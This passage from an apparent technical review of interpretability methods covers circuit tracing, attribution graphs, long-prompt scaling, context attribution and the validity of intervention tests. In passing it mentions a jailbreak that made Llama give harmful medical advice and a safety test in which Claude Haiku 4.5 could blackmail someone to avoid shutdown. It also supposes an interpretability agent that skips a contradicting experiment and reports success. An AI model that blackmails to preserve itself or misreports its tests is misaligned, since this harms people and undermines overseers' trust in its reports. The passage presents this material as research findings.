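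The researchers also used the pipeline to find groups of neurons behind a jailbreak that made the Llama model give harmful medical advice. Steering these groups changed the model's behaviour. People are more likely to want an explanation for this kind of output than for an answer about Dallas. But a person still has to choose the number of groups and supply a set of prompts that show the behaviour, which may be difficult when the behaviour has occurred only once.

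### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo label features by experiment instead of by reading old examples. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt and writes four or five short probe prompts about them. Software measures how each feature responds to the probes, and fixed rules assign the feature a role. One feature in the Dallas graph was most active on the word "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. But it peaked on various small words across the probes, most strongly on a "the" just before "capital", so the rules labelled it "say capital".

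The automatic version of the Dallas graph has 458 features in eight supernodes, whereas a human annotation of the same prompt has 21 features in five. When Birardi and Paulo counted everything outside the groups as error, the automatic version scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, against 0.70 and 0.30 for the human one. It got these higher scores by including over twenty times as many features, so it takes longer to check.

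They also tested whether the groups had the expected effects. For a question about another state, they suppressed that state's groups, amplified the ones for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and checked whether the model answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic Dallas groups, 38 with the human ones and none with random features. The comparison covers only one human-labelled graph, and the pipeline produced all the groups for the other 49 states.

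The results varied much more when Birardi and Paulo swapped answers between all pairs of states and tried three other kinds of question.

| Question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
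| First name of an artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A swap counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the software searched for a stronger setting when the default failed. The same procedure applied to the random features, so the labels clearly carry information. However, the success rates would be lower with a single attempt per pair.

The researchers had specified the intermediate step for each type of question in advance, such as the state that links a city to its state capital. For an unexplained output from a production model, researchers would run the trace to find that step. A language model has to guess the relevant concepts before it can write probes for them, so the method could easily miss a mechanism that nobody expects, such as the separate path that estimates the rough size of a sum.

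### Agents that plan and run tests

Grouping and labelling produce a hypothesis that someone still has to test. Several groups have tried giving the testing to agents, language models that can plan experiments, run code and act on the results. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used in November 2026 tested hypotheses about one neuron at a time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, in which an agent studies each component of a circuit by repeatedly proposing hypotheses and designing experiments. A language model then groups the components by function. A researcher still has to specify the task and supply the circuit.

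*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents on a similar task in June, again with circuits already identified. The stronger models usually proposed hypotheses grounded in the evidence. They failed more often at confirming those hypotheses, mainly because their test plans were incomplete or their code had errors. The researchers recommend using agents to assist people and keeping failed experiments visible for human review.

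Better models will probably make fewer coding errors. Incomplete test plans are a more serious problem because they can go unnoticed. An agent may run two sound experiments, skip the third that would have contradicted its explanation, and report success. A person relying on such an agent would spend less time reading features but would still have to check whether the tests could have proved the explanation wrong.

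## How prompt length changes the task

Nearly all the graphs described so far cover prompts of a few dozen tokens. Production prompts are much longer and may contain whole documents, earlier conversation and the results of previous actions. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) points out that frontier models accept a million tokens as standard, while many interpretability studies leave anything over 100 tokens to future work.

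### How a graph grows

The number of feature nodes in a full graph grows in proportion to prompt length, with an average of 235 per token in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the length, because a feature at one token can affect features at every later token. With N feature nodes, there are at most about N²/2 edges between them, since each pair has at most one.

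| | 40-token prompt | 100,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Feature nodes | 9,400 | 23.5 million |
| Possible edges (upper limit) | 44 million | 276 trillion |
| Nodes left if pruning keeps a tenth | 940 | 2.35 million |

The longer prompt has 2,500 times as many tokens and 6.25 million times as many possible edges. Storing every possible edge as a two-byte number would take about 550 terabytes. The true number would be lower, because edges can only run forwards through the layers and the text, but it would grow at the same rate.

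For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can build the graph adaptively instead of computing all of it. They start from the output, compute the inputs to the most influential nodes found so far, and repeat until the graph reaches a target size. They count everything unexplored as error. Stopping at a target size limits the number of backward passes, although each pass takes longer on a longer prompt. This approach should work well when a few features have most of the influence. But Rosser and colleagues warn that meaningful signals become more diffuse as the context grows, and a graph of fixed size would then cover less of the computation.

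Each graph explains only one output token, so a 500-token answer would need 500 graphs, and the later ones would need the answer so far as part of their input. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces this work by tracing selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and building compact graphs for whole sentences. Because it traces only selected tokens, the account can miss anything that happened at the others.

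Attention probably also matters more in long prompts. To answer a question about a long contract, a model uses attention to find the relevant clause among thousands of sentences, but the graph holds attention fixed. This is already a problem in short prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect it mainly affected the attention patterns.

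The later method that explains attention with pairs of features also becomes harder to use as prompts get longer. If there are 10,000 feature pairs for every two positions, the method would have to rank a billion pairs for a single head at the last token of a 100,000-token prompt.

### Circuit methods on longer text

Many automatic circuit methods avoid this growth by ignoring position. They treat an attention head as a single node wherever in the text it acts, which can hide important connections. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a connection that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another. The scores add up to zero, so the method ranks the connection as unimportant. On one task in GPT-2 Small, this cancellation changed 17% of the top-ranked 1% of connections, while rankings from different samples of the same data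 differed by only about 4%.

Their own method scores every connection separately at each position. It uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if the connection had its value from a different prompt. The nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers rather than features, so there are far fewer of them per token. The graphs are still large for prompts of one or two sentences:

| Model | Task | Average number of edges |
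|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Naming the person who received something | about 590,000 |
| Llama 3 8B | Naming the person who received something | about 25.7 million |
| Llama 3 8B | Deciding which profession a pronoun refers to | 33–34 million |

The number of edges grows with prompt length because of how Haklay and colleagues define an edge. GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 edges within each token position and 432 between each pair of positions (three for each of its 144 heads). In a 16-token prompt, edges between positions make up about a tenth of the total. A 100,000-token prompt would have over two trillion edges between positions, more than 99% of the total.

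Haklay and colleagues handle prompts of different lengths by grouping tokens into spans that have the same role in every example, such as the subject of a sentence, and treating each span as one position. A language model can define the spans. When it was also given information about which tokens mattered most to the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-defined spans. However, the method uses 500 examples with the same structure to find a circuit for a task, and a user's long prompt usually has no such set of matching examples.

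For 100,000 tokens, one head's attention pattern has ten billion entries and takes up 20 gigabytes. Stream, a method from Rosser and colleagues, discards most of the attention links. It divides the text into blocks of, for example, 32 tokens. For each block, it keeps links to only the k blocks with the strongest attention scores, which it finds by repeatedly narrowing the search. It then looks for the smallest k at which the model still produces the same next two tokens. Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of its length.

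Rosser and colleagues designed Stream for inputs of 100,000 tokens or more, but their case studies stop at 20,000 tokens and use models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. In written reasoning about maths problems, up to 10,000 tokens long, Stream removed 97–99% of the attention links. They also hid one fact in a long irrelevant text and asked the model to retrieve it. Stream removed 90–96% of the links, and the route from the fact to the answer remained visible. When Stream removed more links, the model failed to retrieve facts near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens.

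Stream leaves out the MLP layers, so it can show where information may have travelled but not what the model did with it. Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims for the links it keeps. A match on two tokens is weak evidence that the remaining links explain a long answer, although in their tests a model that matched on two tokens typically reproduced the rest of the output. The heads that seemed most important changed with the length of the text, so findings from a short version of a prompt may not apply to the full one.

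Der and colleagues reduce the number of nodes with their turn-averaged features, which describe a whole conversational turn at once. Each turn has about 128 active features per layer, however long it is. They estimate that a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens would have about 5,000 nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 if each feature described a single token. The conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense had 14 turns, and its graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges. Pruning reduced these to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges.

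The features also gave sensible descriptions of documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times as long as the average training example. That test covered only which features were active, not how they affected an output. Even with averaging, graphs of very long transcripts would be large. An agent's transcript can contain nearly 2,000 actions, and at one turn per action, a graph of four layers would have about a million nodes.

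Averaging features over a turn loses detail. A language model matched a list of features to the right text out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% of the time with the best list of single-token features. But it judged the turn-averaged list to be the more complete description of a turn about 80% of the time. Turn-averaged features are therefore better suited to explaining why a reply was evasive than why it contained a particular number.

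Der and colleagues also tested the edges by adding a small vector in the direction of one feature throughout a turn and measuring the change in another feature. The edge weights predicted these changes fairly well, but less well as conversations grew from two turns to six. This is a concern because the method is meant for much longer conversations.

In another experiment, they wrote a system prompt (standing instructions for the model) with 12 paragraphs and asked eight questions, each related to one paragraph. They measured the relevant paragraph's share of the system prompt's influence on the output and compared it with the same paragraph's share for a neutral request. The share was always higher for the related question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. When they asked the model to multiply 347 by 28, the maths paragraph's share rose from 6.2% to 7.0%. This was still below the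 8.3% it would have had if every paragraph had equal influence, so they could not have picked it out from the graph without the neutral comparison.

### Scoring the parts of a prompt

A simpler way to find which parts of a long prompt mattered is to change them and see what happens to the output. Most input attribution methods are based on this idea and ignore the model's internal steps.

Suppose a prompt contains three sentences:

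1. The invoice is due on 3 May.
2. Payment must reach us by 3 May.
3. Late payments cost an extra 5%.

In an invented example, a customer asks what she will owe if she pays the £200 invoice on 10 May, and the model outputs "£210". Let v(S) be the probability of that output when the three-sentence prompt keeps only the sentences in the set S. The probability is 0.8 if S includes sentence 3 and at least one of the other two, and 0.2 otherwise.

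The simplest method deletes one sentence at a time and measures how far the probability falls:

score_i = v(all sentences) − v(all except i)

Deleting sentence 3 lowers the probability by 0.6. Deleting either of the other two changes nothing, because the remaining one still gives the due date. Both therefore score zero, although the model can't answer correctly without at least one of them.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by averaging a sentence's contribution over every set of other sentences it could join. With n sentences in total:

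φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't include sentence i, and |S| is the number of sentences in it. Sentence 1 only makes a difference when it is added to sentence 3 alone. That set has a weight of 1! × 1! / 3! = 1/6, so sentence 1 scores 0.6 / 6 = 0.1. Sentence 2 gets the same, and sentence 3 gets 0.4. The scores add up to 0.6, which is the difference between the full prompt and one with no sentences. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ runs of the model, which is eight here but over a million for 20 sentences, so in practice researchers approximate the scores.

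ContextCite, a method from 2024, deletes random sets of passages and fits a linear equation to the results:

v ≈ w_0 + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + w_3 z_3

Each z is 1 if the prompt includes that sentence and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights serve as scores. ContextCite also favours equations in which most weights are zero, which suits long prompts where only a few passages matter. Without that preference, fitting the equation to all eight possible prompts gives these weights:

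| Sentence | Single deletion | Shapley value | Linear equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Due on 3 May | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2. Payment by 3 May | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 3. Extra 5% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The equation predicts that deleting one date would lower the probability by 0.15 and that deleting both would lower it by 0.30. The actual drops are 0 and 0.60, because either date alone is enough, which a sum of separate weights cannot represent.

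Later methods are mostly designed to reduce computation. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, AttriBoT approximates single deletions efficiently, and TracLLM combines them with a search that makes long prompts manageable. TokenShapley scores individual tokens by combining Shapley-style values with a search for similar internal states.

Gradients are cheaper still. If e_i is the vector for token i at the start of the model and m is the output score, a common formula is:

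score_i = e_i · ∂m/∂e_i

One forward and one backward pass give a gradient-based score for every token, so the number of passes doesn't increase with prompt length. Haklay and colleagues use the size of similar scores to indicate which tokens matter when the language model defines spans. But a gradient measures the effect of a very small change. If the model being studied is already confident, small changes may have almost no effect, even when deleting the passage would reverse the answer. Integrated gradients, which Arora and colleagues applied to neurons, reduce this problem.

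Computing gradients also requires the model's weights. Outsiders can still use deletion on a closed model if the developer reports token probabilities, or if they run the model often enough to estimate them.

### Overlapping passages and prior knowledge

Long prompts often state the same thing more than once, as the invoice does. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* measured the effect of this on cybersecurity questions with six passages each. Given only the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest, Qwen 3 32B gained as much accuracy as it did from all six. But removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, presumably because the other passages contained much of the same information. Testing the ranking only by removing passages would therefore have underestimated how useful the top three were.

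A model's training can have the same effect as a repeated passage. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on the source documents for half of the passages, then compared the scores before and after. The passages' rankings changed considerably, and agreement between the two sets of rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores also tended to fall for the three methods that rely on the probability of the response. The researchers adapted four methods to tell which passages the model had already learned, but none did appreciably better than chance.

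They count the changed rankings as a failure, but whether that is right depends on what the score is for. If the model would have given the same answer without a passage, a low score correctly describes the passage's effect on that output. But it doesn't show that the passage is irrelevant, and a user who reads it that way while checking an answer against its sources might discard the passage that supports it.

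The tests of these methods have a similar bias, because tests that use deletion favour methods that use it too. On questions that require facts from several documents, TracLLM's scores for Qwen 3 8B predicted the effects of deletions far better than TokenShapley's did (0.81 against 0.12). But TokenShapley came slightly ahead on the cybersecurity questions, with three passages selected, when the researchers used a measure they had devised to combine the model's accuracy on the selected passages with the stability of the rankings (0.47 against 0.45). Calling a score "faithful" therefore means little unless the claim specifies the test.

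### Baselines, sanity checks and impossibility theorems

Every score based on a comparison depends on what the prompt is compared with. Deleting the sentence about the 5% charge shows why the model answered "£210" rather than "£200", while changing 5% to 10% shows why it answered "£210" rather than "£220". Both comparisons are reasonable, but they can produce different scores for the same sentence. Text has no neutral baseline. Deleting a sentence can make the next one hard to follow, and replacing tokens with blank vectors gives the model an input unlike anything in its training.

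A method can also produce convincing scores that have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained model's weights with random ones, which should change the highlights completely. The highlights from one method, Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed when they randomised the later layers. The same test works for text. A method must pass it to explain what a particular model did, but passing is not enough.

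Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their theorems apply to methods that meet two conditions:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline (or its average output over a set of baselines).
- Linearity: if one model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

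Shapley values and integrated gradients meet both conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for sufficiently rich classes of models, which neural networks easily form, such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves when an input changes.

In a model with a single numerical input, completeness requires the input's score to equal the difference between the output at the real value and the output at the baseline. Two models can have the same outputs at those two points, and therefore the same score, but differ everywhere else. If the input rises slightly above its real value, one model's output may rise while the other's falls.

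The theorems describe what can happen when nothing more is known about the model, so they don't prove that the scores are useless for every trained model. Single deletions, plain gradients and ContextCite's sparse equation generally fail at least one of the conditions, so the theorems don't cover them, though these methods may have other faults.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on inputs that test it. To find out whether the customer would still owe £210 if the invoice were due on 12 May, it is better to change the date and rerun the model than to infer the answer from a score.

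### Following influence through the generated text

The methods so far relate the prompt directly to the answer, but models often write out their reasoning first, and later sentences depend on earlier ones. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduced a framework called CAGE to account for this dependence. The nodes in CAGE's attribution graphs are pieces of text, rather than features inside the model as in circuit tracing.

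CAGE starts with any method that scores how much each earlier piece of text influenced a generated one. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated piece sum to one. It then adds up the influence along every path, as Ameisen and colleagues do when they prune feature graphs.

Suppose the model first wrote "That would be a week late" and then "You owe £210". In another set of invented numbers, the two date sentences each have half the influence on the first statement. The second statement gets 0.6 of its influence from the first and 0.4 from the sentence about the 5% charge. A method that counts only direct influence from the prompt assigns the date sentences no influence on the final answer. CAGE also counts influence that passes through the first statement, so it assigns each date sentence 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the charge sentence 0.4.

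Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters, on tasks that require several steps of reasoning. CAGE improved score quality by up to 40% on average, and by 134% in the best case, compared with methods that count only direct influence. They did not compare it with methods that fit an equation, such as ContextCite. CAGE makes no difference when the answer is one sentence long.

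CAGE can't correct errors in the scores it starts from. If those scores came from single deletions, both dates could score zero at the first step and would get no credit later. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which hides any passage that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would make the totals unstable, and cite Guided Backpropagation as a precedent. That method did badly in the test with random weights. CAGE may not have the same fault, but this is a good reason to run the test on it.

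The rescaling can also make an answer look better grounded in the prompt than it was. Because the influences on each generated sentence must add up to one, CAGE attributes the sentence entirely to earlier text, even if the model relied mostly on what it learned in training.

Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as a way to trace influence between pieces of text, not as a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation. In the invoice example, it shows that the final answer depended on the statement that payment would be a week late, but not how the model compared the two dates or worked out 5% of £200. Those steps happen inside the forward passes, so finding them still requires a circuit method. Researchers could use CAGE's scores to cut a long prompt down to the passages that mattered and then trace the short version. But the trace would explain the model's answer to a different prompt,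 and the model may have reached its original answer in another way.

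## Testing an account against the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, no matter how short the prompt is, so researchers have to test its claims by intervening on the original model. An account that passes such a test meets the intervention standard, though some of these tests are much easier to pass than others.

### Replacing Texas with California

In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these groups of features one at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku by setting them to a negative multiple of their original values. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced the activity of "Texas" and "say Austin" but barely affected "say a capital". Inhibiting "capital" reduced "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The model's answers also changed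 sensibly, to other state capitals when they inhibited "Dallas" and to something that was not a capital when they inhibited "say a capital".

Inhibiting features can change an answer just by disrupting the model, so a better test is to predict a particular new answer. The researchers traced the same question with Oakland in place of Dallas and found California features where the Texas features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which general disruption would be very unlikely to produce.

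The researchers repeated the swap with features for other places. When these places were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit. The swaps are good evidence that the model uses a state to find the capital, but they don't show how much it relied on that step for the original answer. The graph also has a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which a strong enough California signal could have overridden.

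Interventions can also support the outline of an account but not its details. For the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found that inhibiting the features for a final digit of 6 or 9 suppressed the pathway for the last digit of the sum and left the pathway for its rough size mostly intact, as the graph predicted. With the 6 inhibited, the model confidently answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. By the same logic, inhibiting the 9 should have given 92 (6 + 6 = 12), but the model answered 91.

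### Checks that cannot fail

A cross-layer feature is hard to change without double-counting its effects because it writes to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. Inhibiting its output at layer 2 may already change what layer 3 computes, so inhibiting its output at layer 3 too could count part of the effect twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure called constrained patching:

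1. Run the model normally and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers, such as 1 to 5, and calculate what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature's contribution changed.
3. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at the calculated values and the attention patterns fixed at the recorded ones.
4. Let the MLP layers after the range respond freely, and measure the later features and the output.

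Inside the range, one feature's response to a change cannot affect later features. For example, changing a feature in layer 1 may activate a feature in layer 3, but that feature cannot alter the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5, because these are already fixed.

As a result, some of the graph's claims pass the test automatically. Suppose the graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting the output. The edge from A to B is A's activation multiplied by a weight, a_A · w_AB. If researchers multiply A's activation by M and B reads from a layer inside the range, the input to B changes by:

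Δh_B = (M − 1) · a_A · w_AB

The predicted change is the edge multiplied by M − 1, so observing it only confirms that the software calculated the edge correctly. Ameisen and colleagues describe such direct effects as "nearly forced to be confirmed". Testing the account requires checking whether C and the output also change as predicted.

Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why effects beyond the patching range can differ from those the graph predicts. A mechanism missing from the graph may overwhelm the predicted effect, or the chain of steps may exist only in the replacement model. They treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and constrained patching does not guarantee these changes. The answer "Sacramento" is therefore better evidence than the fall in "Texas" activity after they inhibited "Dallas", because the method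 may have partly guaranteed that fall.

Iterative patching would capture more of the knock-on effects by letting features inside the range respond to each other, but it requires encoding and decoding the activations repeatedly, and the errors can cascade. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges because it is more precise.

The researchers also acknowledge that their tests were very coarse. They usually changed a whole supernode at once and checked only whether other features went up or down, whereas a fully accurate graph would predict the effect of changing any feature, at any layer, on any other feature. They typically tried several layers as the end of the intervention range and reported the one with the largest effect. They also chose the strength of many interventions by trial and error. These choices made it easier for a wrong account to appear correct.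 Fixing the layer and strength in advance would make a success more convincing.

### Testing many features at once

Ameisen and colleagues came closer to that with 20 prompts on their 18-layer research model. They switched off every feature in each graph, one at a time, and measured how much the activation of each later feature changed. The average Spearman correlation between these changes and the graphs' influence scores was 0.72, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship between them. The graphs were therefore a fairly good guide to which features affected which.

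Two choices weaken this result. The comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative. The researchers also held the MLP outputs fixed from the feature's own layer to two layers later, where direct effects are almost certain to match, and this probably raised the correlation. In a separate test on the output, influence scores predicted the effect of switching off a feature better than the feature's direct edges or activation did.

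Another experiment measured mechanistic faithfulness more directly. The researchers made the same change at one token position in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared how activations in later layers shifted. One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The normalised squared error, which is the squared size of the mismatch divided by the squared size of the shift, was about 0.4. Most of this error came from direction rather than size, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 produces an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 however the shifts are scaled.

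The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The direction of the shift gradually became less accurate, and its size could be far off, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect this is because the original model rescales its residual stream at each layer, while the replacement model uses fixed denominators. Larger transcoders were also slightly less accurate in direction. A larger transcoder therefore improves coverage but does not make its steps more like the original model's.

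Per-layer transcoders did about as well on direction. Their error was lower one layer after the change, but with the largest transcoders the error grew slightly faster in later layers.

These results suggest that graphs are more reliable for short chains of features than for long ones. If an account depends on an effect many layers later, researchers should test that effect separately. The successful case studies don't contradict this, because they tested only a few chosen groups and looked only for coarse effects.

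### Features that look alike

Changing a whole group of features can also hide which of them mattered. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) at Anthropic investigated this in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, a short report of preliminary results from May. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that were active on the same token. Both had example passages about green and promoted words for green. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

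The researchers then looked at which later features each one usually influences. The feature that had changed the answer usually influences features for naming colours, while the other influences features for hex codes, which represent colours as numbers. This suggested that the second feature would matter if they asked for the hex value of green. When they inhibited it on that question, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Their account of this feature correctly predicted an effect on a new prompt, so it meets the prediction standard as well as the intervention standard.

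They repeated the comparison with ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one. The score is 0 if the right feature always comes first, and random guessing would give 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Example passages | 0.457 |
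| Example passages and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Example passages and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than chance when given the information that researchers normally use to label features. Knowing the later features helped, but its rankings were still often wrong. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a good reason to test features individually before naming one as a cause.

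The same problem came up in a safety test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The researchers found several features related to desperation, but only one made the model attempt blackmail when strengthened. That feature was also the only one whose later connections suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

### A mechanism known in advance

Researchers can also test circuit tracing on a mechanism already worked out by other means. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien showed how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain MLP neurons promote two-digit endings greater than the starting year and suppress smaller ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to find this mechanism with a cross-layer transcoder of about 590,000 features.

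The researchers traced the single prompt about 1711, then calculated which endings its most influential features promoted for about 100 other starting years. Several features favoured larger numbers, as expected. But the most influential feature for the ending "18" promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 1711, which looks more like a memorised case than a comparison. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, although it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence.

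The feature labels were also uncertain. For many features, the example passages and the calculated effects suggested different roles. In its example passages, one feature seemed to respond to the largest year, but its effects hardly depended on the starting year.

Goodfire concludes that the method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but gave a less clean picture. This may be partly because it used one prompt, while the 2023 study combined many. A developer trying to explain a single output after an incident may also have only one prompt. The comparison calculated effects rather than measuring them by intervening in GPT-2 Small, so on its own it shows only that the graph was plausible and broadly agreed with an independently tested account.

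### Scores that depend on the test

Before attribution graphs, researchers usually tested a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and checking whether the circuit could still do the task. The best-known example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", it helps the model choose "Mary" over "John". Their faithfulness score compared how strongly the circuit and the full model preferred the right name:

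faithfulness = (circuit's preference / full model's preference) × 100%

The circuit scored 87%, but the score depended on how the rest of the model was disabled. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) replaced activations with an average or with values from another prompt, disabled whole components or only the connections between them, and did this at every token or only at some. Some of these choices raised the score above 100%, and others lowered it below 0%.

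The score even depended on whether the results were averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit does so by 3 and 1. Averaging these margins first gives 98%, while averaging the two separate percentages (75% and 1,000%) gives 538%. Some of the real prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matched the model well on average but badly on many individual prompts, and an account of a single output needs a good match on that prompt.

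Miller and colleagues think the right way to disable components depends on the question being asked. Setting activations to zero also removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit needs to include the components that provide it. Replacing activations with an average over similar prompts keeps that information and tests only the choice between names. Two different scores can therefore both be correct answers to different questions, provided the researchers say which question they asked.

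Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, extended the criticism from scoring circuits to finding them. Many methods rank components by their causal effect:

S = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Here x is the prompt, x′ is an altered prompt, M is the component's activation and Y is the output score. S is the change in Y when M is set to the value it would have on x′. The researchers tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, drawing new samples from the same data, paraphrasing prompts and varying the settings. Nearly all of these changes produced substantially different circuits.

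For a single output, with x and x′ fixed, researchers can calculate S exactly without averaging over a dataset. When the researchers did this for every connection in GPT-2 Small on the task with names, the scores varied greatly from prompt to prompt. An account of one output may therefore be accurate and still not apply to a similar prompt. The account also depends on the choice of x′, so it is worth trying several altered prompts and reporting the range. For circuits based on many prompts, the researchers recommend repeating the analysis on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits overlap.

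### Several explanations that fit equally well

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests, a problem called non-identifiability that more stable measurements would not solve. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They could interpret each circuit as a sequence of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations.

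They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 matches between the network and the algorithms, with both algorithms represented. Each match passed every intervention test, which swapped values between inputs much as Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California. Even perfect results on such tests may therefore not identify a single correct account.

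Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. This may be mildly encouraging for interpreting language models, which learn many tasks.

It is unclear how far these results apply to production models. The researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

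For a given model, prompt and transcoder, a fixed calculation produces the full attribution graph, which avoids the ambiguity of a search that could have returned many different circuits. Ambiguity still comes from the choice of transcoder, the pruning and the grouping. For example, the two transcoder designs gave different accounts of how a model gets from Copenhagen to Denmark.

Having only one output to explain makes the problem worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that if some explanation answers every question about a model correctly, asking fewer questions never reduces the number of perfect explanations. An account of one prompt has to answer fewer questions than an account of a skill, so more competing accounts can fit.

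One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. If a developer wants to know whether changing the state would change the capital, any account that predicts this correctly is good enough. The reply is weaker when rival accounts disagree about what the developer wants to know, such as whether a model worked out an answer or copied it from a hint. In the XOR experiments, choosing the simplest account didn't settle which one to accept.

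*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends different remedies depending on why many explanations fit. If the tests only observe the model, researchers can restrict the kinds of explanation they consider. If the model has several pathways that could each produce the answer alone, researchers need more varied interventions. In the Dallas case, they could inhibit the path through "Texas" and the shortcut separately and then together. Swaps usually distinguish between accounts better than switching features off, but the XOR experiments show that more than one account can still fit after swaps.

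### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper describes a similar result for a language model that had random weights and so had learned nothing. Many of its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

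A standard correction removes the false correlations, but the probe's accuracy really is above chance, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. Probe accuracy should therefore be compared with results from a random network rather than with guessing. The same concern applies to the readability scores that Heap and colleagues examined.

The paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on the trained network and on B randomised versions. If k of these do at least as well as the trained network, the p-value (the probability of doing this well if training made no difference) is:

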